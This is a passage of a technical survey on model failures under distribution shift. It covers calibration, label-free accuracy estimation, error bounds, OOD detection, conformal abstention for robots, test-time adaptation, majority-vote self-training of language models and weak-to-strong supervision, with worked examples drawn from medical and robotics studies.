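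Tabbara and colleagues consider using such models for pseudo-labelling, where their labels would train a smaller failure detector. If RoboBrain2.5-8B supplied the labels, 246 of the 250 failures would be marked as safe in the training data. The detector could then agree with RoboBrain2.5-8B almost perfectly and still be useless as a safety device.

In the same paper, a useful score and a dangerous error rose together under shift. Tabbara and colleagues trained a filter that overrides a robot's action when it might hit a forbidden object but allows contact with other objects. When they replaced the objects in a table-wiping task with new ones, the filter intervened less often. As a result, the robot made permitted contact in 70% of trials, up from 56%, but collisions with forbidden objects also rose, from 38% to 56%.

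### Failures that give no warning

Some errors are easier to catch than others, so the number of errors can fall while the danger rises. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) studied models that draw a box around a person in an image. They caused failures with simulated patterns on the person's body and distinguished omissions, where the model draws no box, from boxes in the wrong place.

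For one model, InternVL3-2B, they found the following rates on familiar kinds of photographs and on street scenes from a different dataset.

| | Familiar photographs | Street scenes |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 56.7% | 4.6% |
| Box in the wrong place | 1.0% | 30.8% |
| All failures | 57.7% | 35.4% |

The failure rate fell by 22 points, but misplaced boxes became about thirty times as common. Liang and colleagues consider these more dangerous because a control system receives a normal-looking box with no sign that it is wrong. Two other models that can search for objects named in text showed a similar change. The three conventional detectors in the study still failed mostly by missing objects.

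The percentages count only images in which the model could find the person behind a plain grey patch. For InternVL3-2B this left 305 of the 999 street scenes, so the two columns cover rather different selections of images. The failures in this study were also caused deliberately, and ordinary failures might not change in the same way. An empty result is also correct for an empty street, so the system can detect an omission only if it has another reason to expect a person, such as having found one a moment earlier.

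For a classifier, the equivalent of a misplaced box is a silent failure, a wrong label with high confidence. The usual measure of calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, is the expected calibration error. It sorts n predictions into bins by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) · |acc_b − conf_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, acc_b their accuracy and conf_b their average confidence.

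### Keeping confidence accurate at a new hospital

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts. Four of the tasks were medical: mammograms from different scanners, chest X-rays and retina photographs from different hospitals, and Camelyon17 patches with different stains.

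Many of the methods they compared adjust confidence after training. The simplest, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores z by a constant T before converting them to probabilities, p = softmax(z/T). A value of T above 1 makes the model less confident. Changing T doesn't change the predicted class, so accuracy stays the same. A developer chooses T using validation data, but a value that suits the training hospitals may be wrong for a hospital where the model makes more mistakes.

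Roschewitz and colleagues found that models fine-tuned from large pretrained networks were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data. Averaging several models also improved calibration, especially when developers calibrated each model first. For a single model, adding a few images unrelated to the task, such as photographs of textures, when fitting the calibration adjustment helped most. Recent methods designed for shifts were not necessarily better than simpler ones.

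Improving calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar data. A hospital group that adjusts its detector for a new site should therefore recheck it at the old ones, or use separate settings for each site.

Among models not adjusted after training, those trained with both label smoothing and entropy regularisation had the best-calibrated probabilities under shift. Label smoothing replaces a hard label with a slightly uncertain one. Entropy regularisation here means rewarding uncertain predictions, whereas Lee uses the term for rewarding confident ones. Both methods therefore discourage confident predictions, while training on hard pseudo-labels encourages them. This is a reason to expect overconfident student models at new hospitals, but the study did not include pseudo-labelling, so it doesn't show how large the effect is.

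A well-calibrated model can still fail silently. Suppose a model labels 1,000 patches as normal, each with 98% confidence, and 20 of them contain tumour. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but nobody will review the 20 patches it got wrong. If only 50 of the hospital's patches contain tumour, the model has missed 40% of them.

A team should therefore measure silent misses directly, as the share of all tumours that the model calls normal with enough confidence to avoid review. This can change which model looks safer. Suppose 45 of model A's 50 misses in the earlier example are silent, but only 20 of model B's 100. If pathologists review all the doubtful patches and find the tumours in them, A leaves 45 tumours undetected and B only 20. The team should also account for the work of reviewing, including reviews of patches that the model had labelled correctly.

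Temperature scaling can't remove this problem in a two-class detector. It changes the confidence scores but not the order in which they rank the patches. If the model is more confident about some missed tumours than about most normal patches, no temperature will send those tumours to review without also sending most of the normal patches.

### Whether a safety score measures more than accuracy

Some safety scores rise almost automatically as models become more accurate. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use that term for presenting general improvements in capability as progress in safety. To test for it, they ranked many models by capability and by each safety score, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They measured capability using a dozen general benchmarks for language models and ImageNet accuracy for image models. The results below are for image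 models, and a positive correlation means that more accurate models tend to score better on safety.

| Safety measure | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Brier score | 98.5% |
| Accuracy on ImageNet-A | 97.9% |
| Root mean square calibration error | 15.2% |
| Accuracy under a strong adversarial attack | −41.8% |

Models rank almost exactly the same on ImageNet-A as on ordinary ImageNet. This strengthens the doubts about Noisy Student's 34-point gain on ImageNet-A and is another reason to report effective robustness. The negative correlation for adversarial attacks means more accurate models tended to resist them less well. It comes from 63 models, all trained against such attacks, so the relation may differ for models without that training.

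The two calibration measures give opposite answers because the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, also depends on accuracy. Ren and colleagues split it into two terms. Let C be the model's confidence and P the probability that a prediction with that confidence is correct. Then

Brier score = average of (P − C)² + average of P(1 − P).

The first term is the calibration error, and the second shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose model X is right 70% of the time and always 70% confident, while model Y is right 90% of the time and always 98% confident. X scores 0 + 0.21 = 0.21 and Y scores 0.0064 + 0.09 ≈ 0.096. Lower is better, so Y scores much better even though it is overconfident and X is perfectly calibrated. The root mean square calibration error is the square root of the first term alone, which is 0 for X and 0.08 for Y.

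The Brier score still works for comparing two temperature settings of the same model, since temperature scaling leaves accuracy unchanged. But a teacher and its student usually differ in accuracy, so a better Brier score for the student doesn't show that its confidence is more trustworthy.

Ren and colleagues conclude that about half the safety benchmarks they examined correlate closely with general capability, and they ask researchers to report this correlation for every new benchmark. A safety gain can still be valuable when the correlation is high. If a more accurate detector misses fewer tumours, patients benefit whatever the reason. The correlation matters mainly for judging whether a training method improves safety beyond its effect on accuracy.

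A team can apply the same test to its own students by training, say, ten with different noise settings and seeds, then correlating accuracy with expected harm at a held-out hospital. If the more accurate students consistently cause less harm, accuracy is a reasonable guide during development. With only ten students, a correlation weaker than about 0.65 could easily be due to chance. Even with a strong correlation, the team would still need to count the final model's missed tumours, because a single student can depart from the trend.

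### When a more accurate student did make fewer harmful errors

Lin and Yuh (2024), in *Semi-supervised Learning for Generalizable Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection and Segmentation*, measured both the overall performance and the specific errors of a pseudo-labelled model in an unseen domain. They used Noisy Student to detect bleeding in brain scans. They trained a teacher model on 457 labelled scans from one American institution and used it to label about 25,000 further examinations. They then tested the student model on 481 scans from India, none of which had been used in training.

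Lin and Yuh's overall measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen scan with bleeding a higher score than one without. It rose from 0.907 for a model trained only on the labelled scans to 0.939 for the student. They also compared the two models at thresholds where each found 92% of the scans with bleeding. At those thresholds, the original model correctly classified 63.0% of the scans without bleeding, and the student 80.4%.

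At these rates, both models would miss eight bleeds in a group of 1,000 patients of whom 100 have one, but the student would raise about 176 false alarms instead of 333. The student causes less harm however the hospital weighs the two errors, because it misses the same number of bleeds and raises fewer false alarms. The hospital could also lower the student's threshold to find more bleeds, which would add back some false alarms.

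This is the clearest sign among the medical results that pseudo-labels can reduce harmful errors at an unseen hospital, but it has several limits. Lin and Yuh set the 92% threshold on the test scans. A hospital would have to choose it beforehand, and Lin and Yuh's validation set contained only ten scans with bleeding, too few to choose it precisely. They also selected contrast changes for the student's training, so the noise may account for some of the gain. Although the number of misses was equal, the misses may not have been equally serious, because the comparison does not show how large the overlooked bleeds were or how confident the student was in clearing those scans.

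Lin and Yuh ranked the unlabelled images by the teacher's estimated probability of bleeding, treated the top 10% as positive and labelled every other image as healthy. This suppressed the teacher's frequent false alarms. In a control experiment without the ranking step, the AUC fell from 0.948 to 0.918. But any real bleed outside the top 10% became a training example of healthy tissue. Small or unusual bleeds are the most likely to be mislabelled this way, so a hospital should test the model on them separately.

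Studies of brain metastases, tumours that have spread to the brain, found smaller and less consistent benefits. *Advancing Brain Metastases Detection in T1-Weighted Contrast-Enhanced 3D MRI* (2021) compared a teacher with a Noisy Student at equal detection rates. When both detected 90% of the metastases, the student averaged 8.44 false positives and the teacher 9.23. At 80%, the averages were nearly the same, at 2.91 and 2.94, and further rounds of training brought no consistent improvement. The test appears to have used patients from the same source as the training data, so it provides little evidence about performance at new hospitals.

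*Semi‐Supervised Learning Allows for Improved Segmentation With Reduced Annotations of Brain Metastases* included patients from three other institutions. It tested three training methods, among them Mean Teacher and a method in which two networks learn from each other's pseudo-labels. Tumour outlines improved at the other institutions too, though less reliably than at the original one. False positives fell notably only when the models were trained with half of the labelled scans. With more labels, the outlines still improved but false positives no longer fell, so a hospital with many labelled scans could get a better overlap score and still have just as many false detections to check.

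## Detecting shift, abstaining and adapting after deployment

A hospital that uses a tumour detector collects new patches every day, but nobody labels most of them, so if the laboratory changes its stain, the operator can't simply count the tumours the model now misses. The operator can still estimate the model's accuracy, flag unfamiliar patches, send doubtful ones to a pathologist or retrain the model on the incoming data. Each method depends on assumptions that a shift can break.

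### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Two models agree on an input if they predict the same class for it, so measuring agreement requires no labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that agreement can nevertheless reveal accuracy. When the ID and OOD accuracies of neural networks fall along a line, the agreement between pairs of networks falls along a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. An operator can use this as follows:

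1. Take several neural networks for the same task and measure each one's accuracy on labelled ID data.
2. For every pair, measure how often the two agree on ID inputs and on unlabelled inputs from the new domain.
3. Fit the line Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) = a · Φ⁻¹(ID agreement) + b, and check that the pairs lie close to it.
4. If they do, put each network's ID accuracy into the same formula to estimate its OOD accuracy.

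Suppose a is 0.8, b is −0.2 and a network's ID accuracy is 95%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.95) ≈ 1.645, the formula gives 0.8 × 1.645 − 0.2 = 1.116. The estimated OOD accuracy is Φ(1.116), or about 86.8%.

Baek and colleagues also developed a more accurate version, which uses each network's agreement with the others in the new domain and needs at least three networks. The table gives its average error on five shifts.

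| Shift | R² of the agreement line | Average error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| FMoW-wilds | 0.995 | 1.3 points |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 | 0.993 | 2.1 points |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2 | 0.996 | 3.9 points |
| iWildCam-wilds | 0.424 | 5.0 points |
| Camelyon17-wilds | 0.226 | 5.5 points |

An operator could tell from the low R² values in the last two rows not to trust the estimates. On Camelyon17-wilds, four other label-free methods had even larger errors, averaging 6.8 to 13.6 points.

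An operator with only one network can use states saved during its training. This gave average errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1, another set of new photographs, and 3.6 points on ImageNet-V2. However, states from one run, or students of one teacher, may make the same mistakes, which increases their agreement but not their accuracy. A team should therefore test the method first on a hospital with labelled data. The match between the two lines has also been observed but not proved, and Baek and colleagues found it only for neural networks.

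### Bounding the error with a critic

An error estimate that is right on average can still be far too optimistic for one hospital. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, instead derived an upper bound on the error, called Dis². The operator trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on source data and disagree with it as often as possible on target data. If the trained critic still disagrees with the model on few target examples, the model's error on the target is probably low.

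Let e_S be the model's error on n_S labelled source examples. Let d_S and d_T be the shares of source and target examples on which the critic and the model disagree, with n_T target examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the target error is at most

e_S + (d_T − d_S) + √((n_S + 4n_T) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · n_S · n_T)).

Suppose the model's source error is 5%, and the critic disagrees with it on 4% of source patches and 20% of target patches. With 10,000 patches from each domain and δ = 0.01, the last term is 3.4 points, so the error bound is 5 + (20 − 4) + 3.4 = 24.4%. With only 500 patches from each domain, the last term would be 15.2 points.

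The bound requires d_T − d_S to be at least the true increase in the model's error. This is plausible because the critic is trained to find the worst case, while the true labels weren't chosen to make the model fail. An operator can't confirm this condition without labels, but Rosenfeld and Garg checked how often the bound held on 11 image datasets.

| Method | Held, most training methods | Held, domain-adversarial training | Average gap, most training methods |
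|---|---|---|---|
| Dis², critic uses all features | 100% | 100% | 28.1 points |
| Dis², critic uses class scores only | 98.9% | 75.0% | 15.0 points |
| Thresholded confidence | 30.0% | 18.3% | 6.7 points |
| Average confidence | 12.2% | 1.7% | 10.6 points |

"Held" means that the true error did not exceed the predicted error, and the gap is the average distance between the two. The first column covers ERM, FixMatch and a method that adjusts normalisation layers. Domain-adversarial training makes source and target features hard to tell apart, which also makes it hard for the critic to agree on one and disagree on the other, so Rosenfeld and Garg expected the bound to fail more often with this training. The two confidence methods aim to estimate the error accurately rather than bound it, but they underestimated it in most cases, increasingly so as the true error rose.

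*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) aims to make the bound less pessimistic. Where source and target inputs overlap, Dis² trains the critic to agree and disagree with the model on similar images, so the critic may disagree more than necessary. Mishra and Liu train another classifier to tell the two domains apart, and give target images that look like source images little weight in the disagreement loss. They report bounds that are tighter than those from Dis² and still reliable.

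The refinement also assumes that the model makes no more errors on target images than on source images where the two overlap. This assumption would fail if a hospital changed its definition of a tumour patch, because familiar images would have new labels.

None of these methods separates missed tumours from false alarms, so even a low error bound can hide many missed tumours.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

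OOD detection checks individual inputs instead of estimating average accuracy. Hodge and colleagues use the example of a traffic-sign detector for European roads to distinguish three problems that a monitor might have to catch. The detector may encounter a Chinese sign, which is outside its operational design domain. It may encounter a rare European sign, which is inside the domain but may have too few examples in the training images. It may also fail to learn a sign that the training images do cover. A monitor that measures only distance from the training data can easily miss this last problem, because the sign resembles the training images.

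A detector's overall performance is usually measured by its AUC, which here is the probability that it scores a random unfamiliar input higher than a random familiar one. Suppose a test contains 1,000 unfamiliar patches. In 900 of them the stain is obviously different, and the detector ranks all 900 above every familiar patch. The other 100 show a rare tumour that resembles normal tissue, and the detector ranks them no better than chance. The AUC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. At a threshold that flags 5% of familiar patches, the detector catches about 905 of the 1,000 unfamiliar patches, but only about five of the 100 that show the rare tumour.

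A team should therefore report how many of the model's dangerous errors the detector flags, separately for each kind of case. It should also calculate how many alerts the detector would raise if each kind of case were as common as it is in practice. If ten of 10,000 patches are unfamiliar, a detector that catches nine of them and flags 5% of the rest raises about 500 false alerts. Staff may start to ignore alerts when so many are false.

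Noise injection can be used to estimate uncertainty by disturbing the input or output several times and measuring how much the results disagree, but this disagreement can reflect the added noise rather than any danger. *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this method on simulated robots, adding Gaussian noise to a robot's proposed action to create several candidates. Disagreement between the candidates had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the strength of the noise but almost none with safety violations. When the candidates were drawn from the model's own probabilities instead, disagreement gave some information about safety, though less than a predictor trained on labelled violations did.

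### Abstaining with a calibrated threshold

A model abstains when it passes a case to a person or a fallback system instead of acting on its prediction. Conformal risk control is a way of choosing when to abstain so that harmful errors stay below a target rate ε. Singh and colleagues applied it to robots that pick up and move objects, where nearly all violations were excessive contact forces. The procedure works like this:

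1. Collect n calibration decisions under the conditions expected in use, and record which ones caused a violation.
2. Train a predictor on separate data to give each decision a risk score s.
3. For a threshold τ, count the calibration decisions that caused a violation although s ≤ τ.
4. Choose the largest τ for which this count divided by n is at most ε − 1/(n + 1).
5. In use, let the robot act if s ≤ τ, and abstain otherwise.

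(The paper's formula specifies the smallest such threshold, presumably a misprint, since the robot would then never act.) The term 1/(n + 1) allows for the possibility that the next decision causes a violation. With 375 calibration decisions and ε = 0.05, the threshold can allow at most 17 violations. The target can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), so a team that wants a rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 calibration decisions.

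The guarantee requires the calibration decisions and the next decision to be exchangeable, meaning that they would be equally likely in any order. It limits violations as a share of all decisions, including those where the robot abstains. Singh and colleagues state it for executed actions alone, which is a stronger claim. If a robot acts on 78% of decisions, violations in 5% of all decisions amount to 6.4% of executed actions. A team that needs a limit on executed actions should choose a lower target and measure the violation rate among those actions.

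When the robot never abstained, 8.6% of its actions caused a violation. With a target violation rate of 5%, the median rate among executed actions fell to 2.7%. The robot abstained on 22% of decisions, and the violation rate stayed within the target in 86% of random splits of the data. The calibration data contained action noise with a standard deviation between 0.02 and 0.20. Singh and colleagues then tested stronger noise without changing the threshold.

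| Action noise in the test | Median violation rate | Rate divided by the target of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Same mixture as in calibration | 0.027 | 0.5 |
| 0.20, the strongest in calibration | 0.044 | 0.9 |
| 0.21 | 0.054 | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.087 | 1.7 |
| 0.30 | 0.112 | 2.2 |

At a noise level of 0.25, the robot abstained on only 16% of decisions, less often than before, although its actions had become more dangerous. The risk predictor had not learned to recognise these conditions. An operator who watched only the abstention rate would have thought the situation had improved.

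Singh and colleagues recommend calibrating on a somewhat wider range than expected, such as noise up to 0.20 for a robot expected to encounter at most 0.15. For a tumour detector, this would mean including stronger colour changes and blur than any current hospital produces.

Calibrating on a wider range of conditions can still allow too many violations in severe conditions if most of the calibration cases are mild. Suppose 80% of calibration decisions are mild, with a violation rate of 1%, and 20% are severe, with a rate of 20%. The average is 4.8%, which meets a 5% target, but the rate will rise to 20% if all conditions become severe. Setting a separate threshold for each group reduces this problem. When Singh and colleagues calibrated each task separately, the share of splits that met the target on the worst task rose from 71% to 93%, while the share of decisions executed fell from 80%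 to 74%. Each group needs its own calibration data, with at least 19 decisions for a 5% target.

Choosing the right calibration group matters even more in medicine. If 5% of patches contain tumour, a model that clears every patch without review misses every tumour but still meets a target of 0.05 for harmful errors across all patches. The hospital should calibrate on tumour patches alone, so that the target limits the share of them that escape review.

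New tasks were harder than new mixtures of familiar ones. Singh and colleagues trained the predictor on seven tasks and tested it on three others, where the median violation rates were 0.052, 0.057 and 0.094. They count the first two as successes, although both are slightly above the target. All the experiments were in simulation, so they don't show whether the thresholds would work on a physical robot.

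Abstaining also requires a safe alternative, because a robot that stops may still be pressing on something. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) gives a robot a recovery policy, trained on human demonstrations of how to move away from near-failures. The policy takes over when the predicted risk of an action is too high or too uncertain. In two simulated tasks and one in which a physical robot inserted a USB plug, the system had 13.4% to 57.1% fewer unsafe events than an existing recovery method. Shithil and Liu give no formal guarantee, because the robot learned both the risk predictor and the recovery policy from limited data.

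### Self-training on incoming data

If a shift lasts, the operator may prefer to adapt the model. Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model on the unlabelled inputs it receives, usually without access to the original training data. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) compared four losses for test-time adaptation. In the table, p_t and p_s are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and i is the teacher's most probable class.

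| Method | Loss for one input |
|---|---|
| Hard pseudo-labels | −log p_s(i) |
| Soft pseudo-labels | −Σ_j p_t(j) · log p_s(j) |
| Entropy minimisation | −Σ_j p_s(j) · log p_s(j) |
| Robust pseudo-labels | (1 − p_s(i)^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1 |

Entropy minimisation makes the model more confident in whatever it already predicts. The robust loss limits the influence of wrong labels. If a student gives the pseudo-label a probability of 1%, the ordinary hard-label loss is 4.6, while the robust loss with q = 0.8 is 1.2. In most experiments, Rusak and colleagues changed only the scale and shift parameters of the normalisation layers.

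| Network and test (lower is better) | No adaptation | Entropy minimisation | Robust pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-C corruption error | 76.7 | 51.6 | 50.5 |
| Noisy Student, ImageNet-C corruption error | 28.3 | 23.0 | 22.0 |
| Noisy Student, ImageNet-R error rate | 23.5% | 19.7% | 17.4% |
| Noisy Student, ImageNet-A error rate | 16.5% | 15.5% | 14.8% |

These results were among the best of their time, and they show that adaptation can help even a model already trained with pseudo-labels and noise. The scores measure adaptation, however, because the networks trained on unlabelled test images. Rusak and colleagues also studied fixed shifts and used labelled images with other artificial corruptions to choose the settings. A hospital has a harder problem when its stain, scanner and patients all keep changing.

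Adaptation failed when the starting model misclassified every test image. ImageNet-A was designed so that a ResNet-50 scores zero, and adapting the model raised its accuracy only to 0.13%, about the level of chance.

Fast updates worked best in these experiments. Rusak and colleagues started from fully trained networks and adjusted few parameters, so their finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the results on Camelyon17-wilds, where slow updates may have helped.

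### Collapse over long runs

Entropy minimisation has a trivial solution, because a model that predicts the same class for every input with complete confidence has zero entropy loss. A tumour detector could drift to this solution by calling every patch normal, and its accuracy and confidence on real slides would still look good. Pseudo-labels can lead to the same result through confirmation bias, as each update reinforces the errors of the last.

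A short test may not reveal this. Press and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested adaptation methods on long streams of images whose corruptions kept changing. All but one of the leading methods, including some designed to prevent collapse, eventually did worse than a model that never adapted. Press and colleagues found that resetting an adapting model to its original state at regular intervals matched or outperformed the earlier methods on every benchmark they considered.

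Resetting the model works because it removes accumulated errors, but it also discards anything useful the model learned while adapting. If the original model handles a shift badly, resetting can't make it safe under that shift. Operators should also watch how often the model predicts each class. If the share of patches flagged as tumour suddenly falls from 6% to 1%, the patients may have changed or the model may be collapsing.

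Entropy minimisation and pseudo-labelling remain common. Dong, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels*, describe how researchers have extended both to models such as CLIP. Some methods adapt the model to one small batch of inputs, while others update it continuously on a stream. If the operator discards the changes after each batch, errors can't build up from one batch to the next, but a small or unrepresentative batch can still make the model's predictions worse. Continuous updating can use more data but is more likely to make the model collapse.

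Adaptation also makes earlier safety checks out of date. A conformal threshold applies only to the model and risk predictor that produced the calibration scores. When Singh and colleagues applied one robot policy's risk predictor to a different policy, the violation rate met the target in only 42% of splits. Adapting a model usually changes it less than replacing it, but the team should still recalibrate the threshold before using the adapted model.

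### Deciding what to do

The operator needs some labelled cases from the new conditions, because no label-free method counts missed tumours. If 5% of patches contain tumour, a random sample of 6,000 patches will include about 300 of them. Should the model miss none of these, its miss rate is probably below 1%, provided that the tumours come from many different slides. With such a sample, the operator could proceed as follows:

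1. Look for the cause of the shift. A blurred camera needs repair, and a changed definition of the disease needs new labels. Self-training can't supply either.
2. Continue with the current model if conditions are within the calibrated range, the estimated accuracy is acceptable and the labelled sample shows no rise in dangerous errors.
3. Abstain on the affected cases if any of these conditions fails or is unknown. If people can't review so many cases, stop using the model for them.
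4. If the shift lasts, adapt a copy on part of the unlabelled data while the current model stays unchanged. Test the copy on labelled cases from both the new and the old sites, none of which it trained on. Recalibrate its thresholds, and put it into use only if its expected harm is lower.
5. Return to the earlier model if the new one makes more dangerous errors or its predictions start to concentrate in one class. If the earlier model is also outside its calibrated range, abstain instead.

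## Language models trained on their own labels

Language models can also train on pseudo-labels, but here a label is usually a whole answer, such as the solution to an equation. The labels may come from the model itself or from a weaker model.

### Majority vote as a pseudo-label

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used this variation to produce pseudo-labels. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, works like this:

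1. Sample 64 answers to an unlabelled question.
2. Take the most common final answer as the pseudo-label y.
3. Give each answer a reward of 1 if it matches y, and 0 otherwise.
4. Adjust the model on 32 of the samples so that rewarded answers become more likely.
5. Repeat with the updated model, which may now produce a different majority.

The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, before and after this training. AIME, AMC and MATH-500 contain mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

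| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 29.1% | 27.7% |

These scores measure adaptation, because the model trained on the test questions, though without their answers. Zuo and colleagues also trained the model on one benchmark and tested it on others, and accuracy rose substantially there too. This is closer to a test on an unseen domain, but the benchmarks resemble each other.

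Some of the gain may come from better-organised answers rather than better mathematics. When a smaller model trained on the easiest MATH-500 problems, its accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%, and its average answer shrank from 2,339 to 624 tokens (words or parts of words). Before training, it had scored higher on medium problems (36.3%) than on the easiest ones, which suggests that it often failed to finish or to state its answer clearly.

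The method can work even when many labels are wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues explain that the model's wrong answers varied widely, so even when the pseudo-label was wrong, most of them did not match it and correctly received no reward.

The 92% is less reassuring than it looks, because only about 13% of the model's answers were correct and a program that never gave a reward would have been right about 87% of the time. On a question with a wrong pseudo-label, every rewarded answer is wrong. The overall improvement must therefore come from questions with correct labels, from skills that carry over between questions, or from changes in how the model presents its answers.

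### When the majority is wrong

Suppose a model must calculate a child's dose of medicine. The correct answer is 300 mg, but the model answers 600 mg in 60% of samples and 300 mg in the other 40%. On a second question, it is correct in 60% of samples. The table shows how often the majority vote gives a wrong label for each question.

| Samples per question | Second question, 40% of answers wrong | Dose question, 60% of answers wrong |
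|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 32% | 68% |
| 33 | 12% | 88% |
| 65 | 5% | 95% |

More samples make the label more reliable for the second question and less reliable for the dose question. Suppose the majority answer is now used as the label and each round of training multiplies its odds by 1.5. After three rounds, the model answers 600 mg about 84% of the time, which is the same confirmation bias that pseudo-labelling can cause in classifiers.

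Average accuracy can rise even when training makes the model worse on some questions. If 70 of 100 questions behave like the second question and 30 like the dose question, accuracy rises from 54% to 63%, but wrong answers to the 30 questions become more common and more consistent. A pharmacist who reviewed every answer with less than 80% agreement would have checked all 100 questions before training and none afterwards.

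Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the two sources of error separately. Let ρ be the probability that one sampled answer is correct, when only two answers are possible. The probability that m samples produce a different majority from the model's true majority is at most

exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²).

This term shrinks quickly as m grows, but Wang and colleagues' bound on the trained model's error also includes the share of questions on which the model's true majority answer is wrong, which does not shrink. They add that developers generally can't identify these questions without outside information, since a wrong majority can be as large as a correct one.

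Their experiments show how much harm the training can do. They used five small models and reported accuracy at the end of training instead of choosing the best intermediate version, because a user without labels would not know when to stop training. The table gives results on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. PC-Dr.DPO is their method.

| Model | Before training | TTRL | PC-Dr.DPO |
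|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 39.5% | 10.9% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.6% | 46.0% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.4% | 76.1% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 55.2% | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.5% | Collapsed | 45.8% |

With TTRL, the smallest model's share of wrong answers on MMLU-Pro rose from 60.5% to 89.1%, which is close to chance because most of the questions have ten options. The same model gained 11.6 points on MATH-500, which also tests mathematics. The answer format may explain part of the difference, because wrong answers to a multiple-choice question fall on a few options and can form a majority more easily than wrong answers to an open question, which can scatter over many values.

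PC-Dr.DPO makes smaller updates when the vote is close. It also stores the model's answers when all samples agree for the first time, and trains on them again if a later majority contradicts them. Wang and colleagues report that the method matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, but this count includes two in which every method collapsed. PC-Dr.DPO reduces the harm from unstable votes but not from stable wrong ones, and if the stored answers are wrong, it may help preserve the error.

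Other researchers have tried uncertainty estimates and confidence filters, but *MS-TTRL* (2026) notes that most methods still depend on how often the model gives each answer. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as correct only if it meets strict criteria, and uses negative labels to rule out some answers. Strict criteria remove weak majorities, but an answer of 600 mg would still pass if the model gave it in 95% of samples.

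Zuo et al. and Wang et al. mainly report accuracy, which doesn't measure whether dangerous answers became rarer. To measure that, a team could label a few hundred questions from the new domain and keep them out of training. Before and after training, it would count how many majority answers are wrong, how many of those have strong agreement, and how many could cause serious harm.

### Sampling and rephrasing as noise

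The main source of noise in TTRL is the random choice of words. Before each choice, the model's raw scores are divided by a setting called temperature, so a higher temperature gives more varied answers. Zuo and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for most models and 1.0 for the Qwen mathematics models and for models that write long chains of reasoning.

Image noise varies the input and teaches the student to ignore that variation, whereas sampling varies the output for a fixed question. Sampling helps the model find alternative answers and shows which one it gives most often, but it does not teach the model to ignore changes in the question's wording.

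Rephrasing a question is somewhat like adding noise to an image. A program could use the model's majority answer to one version of a question as the label for another version. If the rephrasing keeps the meaning and the majority answers differ, at least one of them is wrong. But changing "fewer than 20" to "at most 20" can change the correct answer, and comparing the answers doesn't reveal a mistake if the model gives the same wrong answer to both versions.

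Wang and colleagues tested Co-Reward, a method based on agreement between alternative versions of a question. It beat plain TTRL in only two of their 30 combinations. This is weak evidence against rephrasing as a way to improve robustness, because the tests used the training questions and did not measure accuracy on new wordings.

### A weak teacher and a stronger student

Developers may also want to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, as a stand-in for a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. They compared three accuracies: that of the weak teacher, that of the strong student trained on the teacher's labels, and that of the same strong model trained on correct labels, called the ceiling. The performance gap recovered is

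PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 12/20 = 60% of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that only copied its teacher would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, ordinary training on these labels typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. Adding a loss that rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 80%. Ordinary training worked much less well for reward models, which predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Developers have since replaced the models tested. Burns and colleagues warned that the results may overstate how well people could supervise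 future models, because those models may be better at imitating human mistakes than GPT-4 was at imitating the smaller model's.

Later theory supports the basic effect under certain conditions. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) derives error bounds from expansion, the property Wei and colleagues used for self-training. A student can correct its teacher's mistakes if fitting them would force it to make additional errors elsewhere. A powerful student may be able to fit them without those errors, so greater ability does not guarantee better corrections.

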